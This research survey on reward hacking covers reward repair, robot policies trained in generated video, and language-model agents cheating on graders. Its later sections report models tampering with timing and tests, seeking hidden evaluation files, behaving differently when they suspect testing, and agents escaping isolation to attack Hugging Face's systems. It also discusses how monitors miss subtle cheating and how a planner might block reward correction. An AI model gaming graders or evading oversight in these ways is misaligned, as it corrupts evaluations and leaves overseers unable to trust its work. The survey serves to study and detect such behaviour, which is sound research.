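Designers can also reduce the reward wherever the estimates are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains an ensemble of critics and collects several reward ratings for each action. The method lowers an action's weight when the critics disagree about its value or the raters disagree about its reward. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents, with competitive performance on tasks where the reward was correct. The raters were programs with simulated disagreements. The count of incidents also doesn't measure how much true reward the learner gained or lost.

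The method relies on the assumption that uncertain rewards are the most likely to be wrong. This assumption fails for the delivery robot's photographs because the raters all made the same mistake.

Designers can also use disagreement to decide where to collect new ratings. *Repairing Reward Functions* includes a baseline that learns a reward ensemble from scratch and collects preferences where the ensemble's predictions are least certain. After two rounds of updates, this baseline matched the repair method on the traffic task and did worse on the other three. In several tasks, the baselines' true return oscillated or fell as they received more preferences, because a small change in the learned reward could cause a large change in the policy.

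### Repairing the reward from feedback

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of collecting fresh ratings during training. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single stage. Four stages would add about 1.4βd. They left testing this prediction to later work.

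The repair method keeps the designers' proxy and learns a correction to add to it:

1. The learner trains on the current reward.
2. Raters compare its runs with runs of the reference policy.
3. A network learns a correction that makes the reward agree with these preferences, and training starts again.

When the proxy ranks two runs wrongly, either run's reward could be wrong. If raters prefer a real delivery to a photograph, the correction could raise the delivery's reward or lower the photograph's. The method is biased towards lowering the reward of the rejected run, since most known cases of hacking involve rewards that are too high. It is also biased towards leaving the proxy unchanged where it already ranks two runs correctly. Both biases weaken over the rounds, so the method can eventually correct rewards that are too low.

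Policies trained on the repaired reward scored above 0 in all four tasks, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a learner trained on the true reward scores 1. Their final results matched or beat those of every alternative, including the visit-count penalties. The advantage was not statistically significant on the traffic task, and each result averages only three runs. In further tests, the method also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy.

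The preferences came from a program that knew the true reward and made some random errors. People comparing whole runs, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task, might miss the important differences. Training for longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually lowered the true return, presumably because the learner had found an error that the comparisons had not covered.

### Screening experience before learning from it

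Opryshko and colleagues leave the faulty reward in place and control which experiences the learner trains on. Their method first trains a reward model and a critic on data without hacking. When the learner later receives a reward that differs substantially from the reward model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner. Both copies train for the same number of steps, but only one has the new experience in its data. The program then runs both policies, scores them with the current reward model and critic, and discards the new experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

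In one of the grid games, the learner steps on arrows that push a box up or down, and the true goal is to push it up. A faulty cell gives 5 points, but collecting them repeatedly requires pushing the box down. A copy of the learner trained on those points starts heading for that cell. The original reward model has learned to penalize pushing the box down, so it gives this copy a low score and the program rejects the experience.

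Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid games and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary learners hacked the reward. Learners with screening ended up performing about as well on the true reward as learners trained on it. On the robot tasks, they also performed much better than policies that had stopped learning after the first stage, so the screening let useful experience through.

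Much of the benefit may come from the clean starting data. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the initial reward model and removed the screening, the learner still matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above the highest possible return while true performance collapsed.

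Looking ahead several training steps was essential. A version that compared the policy before and after a single update missed the hacks, because one update hardly changes behaviour. By the time the behaviour had changed, the critic and the reward model had already learned to score the hack highly.

The method made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Nearly all the tests also used the real dynamics to score the two copies. In one game, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the method worked only because the experimenters supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition. Opryshko and colleagues accept that screening can't help if the initial reward model values the wrong behaviour. In the boat-racing game, for example, hitting targets earns points from the start, so a learner that circles in the lagoon would pass the check.

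### Learners that plan ahead

Screening works because the learner has to experience a faulty reward before it can learn from it. A learner that can predict the consequences of new actions can instead search for plans that its reward model scores highly, and find an error in that model without ever having tried the behaviour. Collecting new ratings whenever behaviour changes, the usual remedy, would come too late if carrying out the plan once caused serious harm. The plan might even include preventing people from correcting the reward model, if the current model would give a lower score to the learner's behaviour after the correction.

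Experiments support parts of this argument. The Doom controller found its fireball trick in the learned copy of the game before trying it in the real game. Best-of-n selection also finds reward-model errors without any learning.

The severity of the problem depends on whether reward models improve as fast as search does. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations and the largest of 10,000 averages 3.9. To offset that hundredfold increase in the number of plans considered, a reward model would have to cut its typical error by about a third. Heavier-tailed errors would require a larger improvement. A planner that uses the reward model's own structure to look for errors could find them much faster than random sampling would. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and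 they warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.

The main experiments on capability, by Pan, Gao, Yao and their colleagues, used learners without an explicit planner, so they don't test the argument directly. A direct test would fix a reward model, let a planner search through more and more plans, and measure the true reward the first time the planner executes the plan it chose.

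## Robot policies trained inside learned video models

Robotics researchers have begun to train large policies inside generated video, which combines errors in the reward and the dynamics with a very broad policy class. They can still measure how often the robot actually completes its task by running the policy in a conventional simulator or on a physical robot.

### How a robot practises in generated video

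The policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. Designers first train it to imitate human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning could then improve it, but would need a great many attempts on a physical robot. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, replace most of those attempts with generated ones:

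1. The VLA receives an image and an instruction and outputs a short sequence of motor commands.
2. A video model generates the frames that should follow from those commands. The VLA receives the newest frame and outputs the next commands, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.
3. A smaller network, the *judge*, classifies the generated frames as showing success or not. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0.
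4. The training algorithm compares a group of attempts and makes the actions from the successful ones more likely.

The algorithm is GRPO, which Yao and colleagues also tested. It doesn't use a critic, so the runaway value estimates that Sims and colleagues found at the ends of short rollouts can't arise here.

In the notation used earlier, the video model is T̂ and the judge is R̂. The video model may show a successful grasp when the same commands would fail in reality. The judge may score an accurate video incorrectly. It may also incorrectly score distorted frames that no camera would record, and this error is the interaction term.

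Most of the experiments below use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with an exact test of success. LIBERO serves as the real environment, which the video model learns to imitate.

### Errors that build up along a video

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues say errors accumulate for two reasons described earlier: the video model builds on its own predictions, and the policy drifts away from the video model's training data. On a standard measure of visible difference between generated and real frames, where 0 means identical, their model scored 0.047 for 128-frame videos and 0.091 for 512-frame videos.

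WoVR limits these errors in three ways. The video model always receives the first real frame of the attempt along with the most recent frames, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some attempts start from *key frames*, real images recorded near the point where the initial policy usually fails, so the video model has to predict only the critical part of the task, much as in the branched rollouts described earlier. Finally, training alternates between the policy and the video model. The first video model learns from 1,500 real attempts, and the policy trains inside it. The improved policy then makes 1,000 more real attempts, and the video model learns from those before the policy's training resumes.

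The table shows real success rates, in per cent, on two groups of ten LIBERO tasks. The starting policy was trained on one demonstration of each task.

| Version | Spatial tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| No joint updating, 1,500 real attempts | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| No joint updating, 2,500 real attempts | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| No key frames | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Full method | 84.2 | 80.8 |

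With real attempts held at 2,500, joint updating adds 5 points on average and key frames add about 3. Removing either one still left the policy far above its starting point. No version lacks both, so the table doesn't show whether one could make up for the other's absence.

The training curves are closer to the failure this report is about. Before the video model was updated, success in generated video could keep rising while real success lagged behind. The two agreed better after the update. This doesn't meet the strict definition of model exploitation, which requires real success to fall. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe retraining only the video model in that update. If the judge stayed the same, the better agreement suggests that errors in the video had caused the gap, though some of the gap may have come from the judge misreading distorted frames.

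On LIBERO's long tasks, WoVR raised the success rate from 13.8% to 35.8%, while WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in generated video, left it at 13.8%. On physical robots, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0% with a precise Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% with a less precise Piper arm. WMPO reached 64.5% and 18.9%, respectively. Neither method lowered any of these averages.

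Jiang, Zhou and colleagues also replaced the judge with a larger model that scored progress from 0 to 10. The policy learned faster at first but ended at about the same success rate. This comparison doesn't measure how often either judge was wrong, so it provides little evidence about the harm caused by judge errors.

### Packing a phone

Longer tasks give errors more time to build up. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to robots with three cameras. They trained one policy on six physical tasks, including folding a towel and stacking cups, and used 120 real attempts per task to build the video model and the judges. In 20 trials of each task, average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, and all six tasks improved.

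They then taught a two-armed robot to pack a phone, which takes about 70 seconds. The robot must position the base of a box, put the phone in, pass the lid to the other gripper and close the box. When they replayed recorded commands in the video model from the start of the task, the estimated completion rates for the later stages were too high. In one replay, objects drifted or disappeared. When they instead started each stage from real images, the estimates stayed close to the real rates. Nobody had optimised the recorded commands against the video model, so the overestimate existed before any policy had learned to exploit it.

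Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on separate stages, each of which started from real images and had its own judge. They compared several training methods, running 20 real trials of each policy.

| Training | Completed the whole task | Completed the last stage, out of trials that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6 of 20 | 6 of 7 |
| From the start, reward for the whole task | 10 of 20 | 10 of 11 |
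| From the start, reward for each stage | 11 of 20 | 11 of 16 |
| From key frames | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Separate stages, practised as often as the policy reached them | 4 of 20 | 4 of 18 |
| Separate stages, practised equally | 15 of 20 | 15 of 16 |

One policy succeeded 4 times, compared with 6 for imitation, but that difference could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in the last stage, from 6 of 7 to 4 of 18, although the seven imitation trials that got that far may have been unusually easy. Estimation errors alone can't explain the drop, because the policy that practised all stages equally used the same video model and judges and succeeded 15 times. A more likely cause is too little practice at closing the lid, so a policy can get worse in reality without having exploited an error.

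### Discounting unreliable video

WoVR tries to prevent video errors. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, accept that some will remain and reduce the reward for attempts that look unreliable. They train a detector on pairs of generated and real videos of the same recorded commands. It learns to predict how far the two differ in depth, motion, image features and picture quality. During training it gives each short stretch of video a score H between 0 (reliable) and 1 (unreliable), and the policy receives

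(1 − αH) × the judge's reward

where α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, an apparent success earns 0.85 instead of 1.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 50 stretches of video, 18 of which people had labeled false. It scored a false stretch higher than a sound one in about 94% of comparisons. A score based on picture quality alone did so in 31%, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp image doesn't indicate a correct prediction.

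The next table gives real success rates (%) on LIBERO after 200 training steps. Both trained versions use WoVR's type of video model without joint updating.

| Tasks | Imitation only | No discount | Discount, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |

The discount helped on two groups of tasks but slightly hurt on the third, where α = 1 did better, at 66.2%. The paper is inconsistent about whether α was the same for all three groups, but the 61.6% in its main results is the figure for α = 0.3. Tuning α would require real trials.

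All of these policies ended above their starting points. But without the discount, success on the Object tasks fell from 54.2% after 120 steps to 49.6% after 200, while it stayed between 52% and 53% with the discount. Exploitation would produce such a decline, but the ablation doesn't show whether success in generated video was still rising.

The formula also has a weakness when only one attempt in a group succeeds. GRPO measures each reward relative to the group's average and standard deviation, and any discount below 100% shrinks all three by the same factor, which then cancels out. A lone false success therefore influences the policy as much as a lone genuine one. The discount matters only when a group contains several successes with different scores.

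The design can't separate the judge's errors from errors in the video. The detector looks for differences between generated and real frames, so it barely reduces the reward when the judge misreads a faithful video. Chen and colleagues also note that their hand-designed measures may miss some kinds of false video, that most of the tasks are short, and that the detector and the video model train separately. They call their physical results preliminary. With their method, a G1 robot succeeded in 32 of 40 trials across two tasks, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for imitation alone.

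### A faulty judge with the true dynamics

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) show in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that a faulty judge can mislead training even without a learned video model. They trained policies in ordinary simulators and used a general vision-language model as the judge. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a nut and put it in place. The judge often reported success while the arm was still lifting the nut. Across five training runs, the reward from the judge rose, but the robot never completed the task.

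Because the simulator supplied the true dynamics, the false reward must have come from the judge. The measured reward rose, but the true success rate did not improve from zero. It is less clear whether the policy got worse, because the success rate could not fall below zero and a yes-or-no measure can't show whether the robot's movements became less useful.

Gumbsch and colleagues measured the judge's errors on another task, in which the robot moves a can. They cut three successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments. The judge correctly labelled every clip that showed the completed task as a success, but it also gave that label to 26.1% of the clips that ended before the task was complete.

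The remedy is to rewrite the judge's instructions without changing its weights. A second vision-language model is given some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new description of success, which the program keeps if it raises the judge's score on the demonstrations. The score gives a hundred times more weight to avoiding false successes than to recognising true ones. With the best instructions for the can task, the judge reported no false successes in the clips but recognised only 68.8% of the true ones. Policies trained with the new instructions still did better. The clips came only from expert demonstrations, so a policy that behaves differently might still find ways to fail that the judge counts as success.

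The result also held for a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the rewritten instructions succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than the one trained with the original instructions, and did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. This experiment also used real dynamics, so the comparison isolates the effect of the judge.

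### Changing the judge and the video model separately

In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying both kinds of error. They trained a video model on 90 LIBERO tasks, then used it to teach a policy tasks the video model had never seen. A general vision-language model judged success. They compared their video model with two versions that had seen some data from the new tasks, and with the video model from WoVR.

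In the table, the first number in each cell is the *Fréchet video distance*, a statistical measure of how far generated videos are from real ones (lower is better). The second is the gain in real success rate after training, in percentage points.

| Video model's data from the new tasks | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92, +11.2 | 233, +0.8 | 90, +8.0 | 56, +15.6 |
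| 10 demonstrations | 61, +18.6 | 114, +13.8 | 50, +6.2 | 44, +16.4 |
| 500 attempts | 24, +27.4 | 27, +33.4 | 22, +11.2 | 39, +18.4 |
| 2,500 attempts (WoVR) | 45, +27.0 | 92, +25.2 | 42, +14.2 | 81, +3.8 |

On the Spatial, Object and Long tasks, the video models rank in the same order by quality and by real gain. The two orders differ on the Goal tasks, where the best video model gave a smaller gain than WoVR's and the worst gave a larger gain than the second worst.

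The judge's errors probably explain the exception. Wang and colleagues tested the judge on about 10,000 real attempts from each group of tasks. On the Goal tasks, only 61% of the attempts it labelled successful had succeeded, and it detected only about a quarter of the successes. On the Object tasks, both figures were above 90%. When the judge is as unreliable as it was on the Goal tasks, a more faithful video may not lead to a better reward.

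In a further experiment, they combined two of the video models with three judges. One judge was the general vision-language model. Another, Robometer, had been trained on a large set of robot videos that included LIBERO. The third was a small classifier trained on only ten demonstrations from each group of tasks. The table gives the average real success rate in per cent. The policy started at 43.4%.

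| Judge | Video model with no data from the new tasks | Video model with 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 31.7 | 40.0 |
| General vision-language model | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Robometer | 50.6 | 53.2 |

With the small classifier, the policy got worse in reality. On the Object tasks, success halved from 46.4% to 23.2% with the weaker video model. Wang and colleagues write that this classifier lowered success in every group, but their table shows a gain of 0.6 points on the Long tasks with the better video model. Brief training with the true simulator and the true reward lowered success on the Long tasks by 2.6 points, so changes of that size needn't reflect any error in the estimates, but the average fall of 11.7 points is much larger.

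Only the judge changes within a column, so we can attribute the damage to the judge. Replacing the small classifier with the general model added 17.7 points with the weaker video model and 14.5 with the better one. Improving the video model added 8.3 points with the small classifier and 5.1 with the general model. Unlike in the delivery robot example, correcting either component helped even though the other was still faulty. The reported results don't show whether the small classifier's reward rose as real success fell, so the judge did harm, but not necessarily through reward hacking.

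Poor video did less damage than the small classifier's errors, possibly because the video errors were haphazard while the classifier's were systematic. On the Object tasks, the weaker video model was very inaccurate, but with the general judge, real success barely changed.

Wang and colleagues also tested a check for false successes. The program generates the video again from the same commands but with new random noise, and drops the attempt if the judge no longer reports success. This added 2.9 points with the weaker video model and 2.6 with the better one. If a false success appears in three of ten versions of a video, the check will catch it seven times in ten. It can't catch an error that appears every time, and when the judge's two verdicts differ, it can't identify whether the video or the judge was at fault.

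The full method raised success on four new physical tasks from 60 to 86 of 120 trials, using a video model trained mainly on unplanned play and without any attempts at those tasks. The experiment did not vary the judge or the video model.

In the complementary comparison in WoVR+, Zhou and colleagues kept the judge, the starting policy and the algorithm fixed and changed only the environment in which the policy trained. The table shows the percentage of successes in the true simulator from 256 random starting states.

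| Training environment | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Ctrl-World video model | 76.6 | 78.5 |
| WoVR video model, three cameras | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| WoVR+ video model | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| True simulator, same budget of real attempts | 68.8 | 79.3 |
| True simulator, unlimited attempts | 94.5 | 98.8 |

All the video models improved the policy, and the more accurate ones improved it more. The description implies that the fixed judge also supplied the reward in the true simulator. If so, the last row shows that the judge's errors on real images did little harm on these tasks. The gap between WoVR+ and the last row would come from errors in the generated video, from the judge's errors in scoring that video, or from different amounts of training.

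### Combinations that remain untested

None of these five studies varied the policy class while holding both the judge and the video model fixed. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues applied WoVR to a second VLA, but it started with a higher success rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the breadth of the class. The closest test, in WoVR+, changed how the policy explored. Adding independent noise to each motor command makes the arm jitter, and the video model predicts jittery motion less well. On the bottle task, a policy trained this way was below its starting success rate of 79% at all five checkpoints, measured from 100 fixed starting states. A policy trained with a single noise sample shared by every command in a sequence reached 93%. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison in the true simulator, so the jitter may have lowered the success rate through errors in the video or by making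 learning unstable.

None of the five tested several judges with both a learned video model and the true dynamics. Gumbsch and colleagues varied the judge under the true dynamics, and Wang and colleagues varied it under two imperfect video models. But the two groups used different robots, policies and training algorithms, so their results can't be combined in a single table.

The interaction between the two errors also remains unmeasured. Wang and colleagues checked their judge against the true outcomes in real videos, and Chen and colleagues had people mark false stretches of generated video. Measuring how often distorted frames cause a judge to report success would require people to label whether each generated video shows the task completed, and none of the five studies reports such labels.

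## Reports from language-model training and testing

In the robot experiments, researchers could rarely tell whether a false success came from the video model or from the judge. This problem does not arise when a language model works on a real computer. Such a system, called an *agent*, receives a task, runs a command, reads the output and chooses its next command. The computer carries out each command, so no learned model has to predict the result. As with any learner without a world model, only reward error remains, plus critic error if the training algorithm uses a critic.

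The policy class includes almost anything a person could do at the same computer. An agent can write programs, search the disk and install software. Sometimes it can also change files that the *grader*, the program that scores its work, will read later.

Graders for programming tasks usually run a set of tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such graders check only the result, not how the model reached it. Suppose a grader runs ten tests on a program that should sort any list. A real sorting program with a small bug passes nine, while a program that only stores the ten expected answers passes all ten but can't sort any other list. An agent may also interfere with the tests or tools that the grader relies on, which is a case of Everitt and colleagues' corrupted reward channel. In both cases, the grader gives too high a score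 to something that really happened, as the learned reward did with the delivery robot's photographs.

### METR's tests of o3

The rates in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) come from two sets of programming and research tasks. METR, which tests AI models, gave these tasks to OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program interfered with the timing and returned the answer that the scoring system had already worked out.

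METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on the first set, HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the second, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software, so these differences could also have affected the rate.

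METR looked for cheating differently on each set of tasks. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating this way. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so a high score is little evidence of cheating, and staff instead reviewed runs that a second language model had flagged as suspicious.

To compare the score check with the monitoring model, METR applied both to RE-Bench runs by an older model. Both found the same two cases, the score check found one more, and the monitor found another two. The monitor therefore caught two of the score check's three cases. If it caught two-thirds of all cases, its four finds imply a total of six, one more than the five METR knew about. This estimate assumes that the methods miss cases independently, but both would probably miss subtle cheating that earns an ordinary score.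 METR warns that its figures may be significant underestimates.

Some cases are hard to classify. On one task, o3 often tried to read stored answers that didn't exist. METR counted this as cheating because it looked like a habit learned in training, although it couldn't have raised the score.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of the cheating. After o3 had planned its trick for the fast program, METR asked it whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its behaviour was what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions, such as not to cheat, to another task and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of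 20 runs.

People had taken the same tests and were paid more for better scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people could also cheat in easier ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

### Cheating during training

METR gave o3 no reward in its tests, but it takes o3's behaviour there as evidence that the model had learned in training to cheat for reward and that this habit carried over to similar tasks.

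Developers can look for such cheating directly in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff used automated monitors to review the records of a training run. They found that complex cheating, such as attempts to find hidden evaluation files, had become more common during the run and that training had then reinforced it. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original and received a high reward. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training run, which Anthropic rolled back, in which agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned and to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

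Hard tasks can make this reinforcement stronger. Under GRPO, a cheating attempt that is the only success in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.6, as calculated earlier. If four other attempts succeed honestly, its advantage is only about 0.8, the same as theirs. The cheating doesn't have to be common at first. If it occurred in 0.7% of attempts, about 5.5% of groups of eight would contain at least one cheating attempt.

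Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects during training may favour subtler methods, because the penalty doesn't apply to cheating that the monitor misses. According to METR, OpenAI had observed that training a model not to exploit a task sometimes led it to cheat in ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the grader and then repairing them. This removes the reward error instead of adding a penalty based on a second measure, which has errors of its own.

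### How much cheating can change a score

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a person takes. METR estimates time horizons from more than 100 programming tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how METR treated the cheating it detected.

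| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure a horizon as long as 270 hours, and after discarding the attempts that involved cheating, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

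A model's measured success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards the five tasks with cheating and counts three successes out of the remaining five. As a measure of what the model can do honestly, 30% would be accurate only if it would have failed all five discarded tasks without cheating, and 80% only if it would have solved all five. Neither is likely to be exactly right. If the tester missed some cheating, even 30% would be too high.

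METR normally counts cheating as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also considered other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in any public model tested with the same agent software. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the software's prompts can also affect such rates.

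### Different tests, different rates

Phan and colleagues built a benchmark to measure cheating. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, but includes a clue to a forbidden shortcut. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image file's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does, even if the attempt fails. Depending on the task, either a language model or a program that checks recorded actions decides whether the agent cheated.

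They tested nine agents in ten categories. The table shows the results for five of the agents, in per cent.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Drawing competition | Knowledge work | Board games | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 90 | 100 | 2 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 0 | 55 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 100 | 40 | 93 | 75 |
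| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 78 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same average score, but they cheated on different kinds of task. The average also includes one category, out of ten, that measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion, not how often it cheats. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score only means that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

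Small changes in a task's wording can greatly affect how often agents cheat. An existing chess task told agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. The original wording may have led some agents to think they could use a chess program. Reminders to work independently or not to cheat sometimes also reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work.

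The security company Gray Swan runs a separate test of 20 models in 25 scenarios, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated. Among the models listed in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, cheated less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash here but slightly more often on CheatBench. The same model can also have quite different rates on different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% here and 11% on CheatBench. It cheated about 30% of the time on a third, unfinished benchmark, according to peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

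A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In a task with a planted shortcut, peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. In CheatBench, agents that expressed suspicion that their honesty was being tested didn't cheat less than the others, but the benchmark did not include Fable 5.2.

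Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the grader of an ordinary programming task that had no planted shortcut. A low rate of exploitation on tests that a model can recognise may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

Detection errors add uncertainty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human reviewers and language-model judges can be unreliable. It adds shortcuts to programming tasks, and a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This makes it easier to count uses of the planted shortcuts, but the count leaves out any other exploits.

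### Cheating that spreads between agents

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents that should have worked separately escaped their isolation, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to look up solutions. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), however, the investigators infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI found that the agents had misjudged the scorer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

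An incident like this can't show how much the agents' messages contributed to the cheating, because the agents that joined in may already have been the most likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect by controlling what agents saw, in 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

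After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Earlier exposure also affected behaviour on new problems. With no earlier submissions to look at, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

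What an agent reads can considerably change how often it cheats. A developer who tests each agent alone could greatly underestimate how often the same model will cheat in a group.

### Causes and restrictions

Tests of finished models can measure how often they cheat under particular conditions, but can't establish why. A grader may have rewarded the same trick in training, or a different trick from which the model generalised. In some cases, the model may have misunderstood what the task allowed. To check whether a suspected flaw in the grader is responsible, a developer could train two copies of a model in the same way, but fix the flaw for one of them.

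Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity to cheat. The newer models are more capable, but they also had different training, so this result doesn't show that greater capability caused the additional cheating.

It is also unclear whether a narrower policy class would have prevented the cheating. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks with fewer permissions. The nearest evidence is a test that OpenAI ran after the July incident. With ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, and a system prompt gives a model instructions without making any action impossible. The fall may therefore have come from better instructions rather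 than tighter restrictions.

The restriction needed also depends on the exploit. In the sorting example, denying the agent access to the grader's files would stop it from changing the tests. But if the task description listed the ten expected answers, the agent could still store them in its program, because that requires only the ability to write code, which it also needs to sort the list properly.
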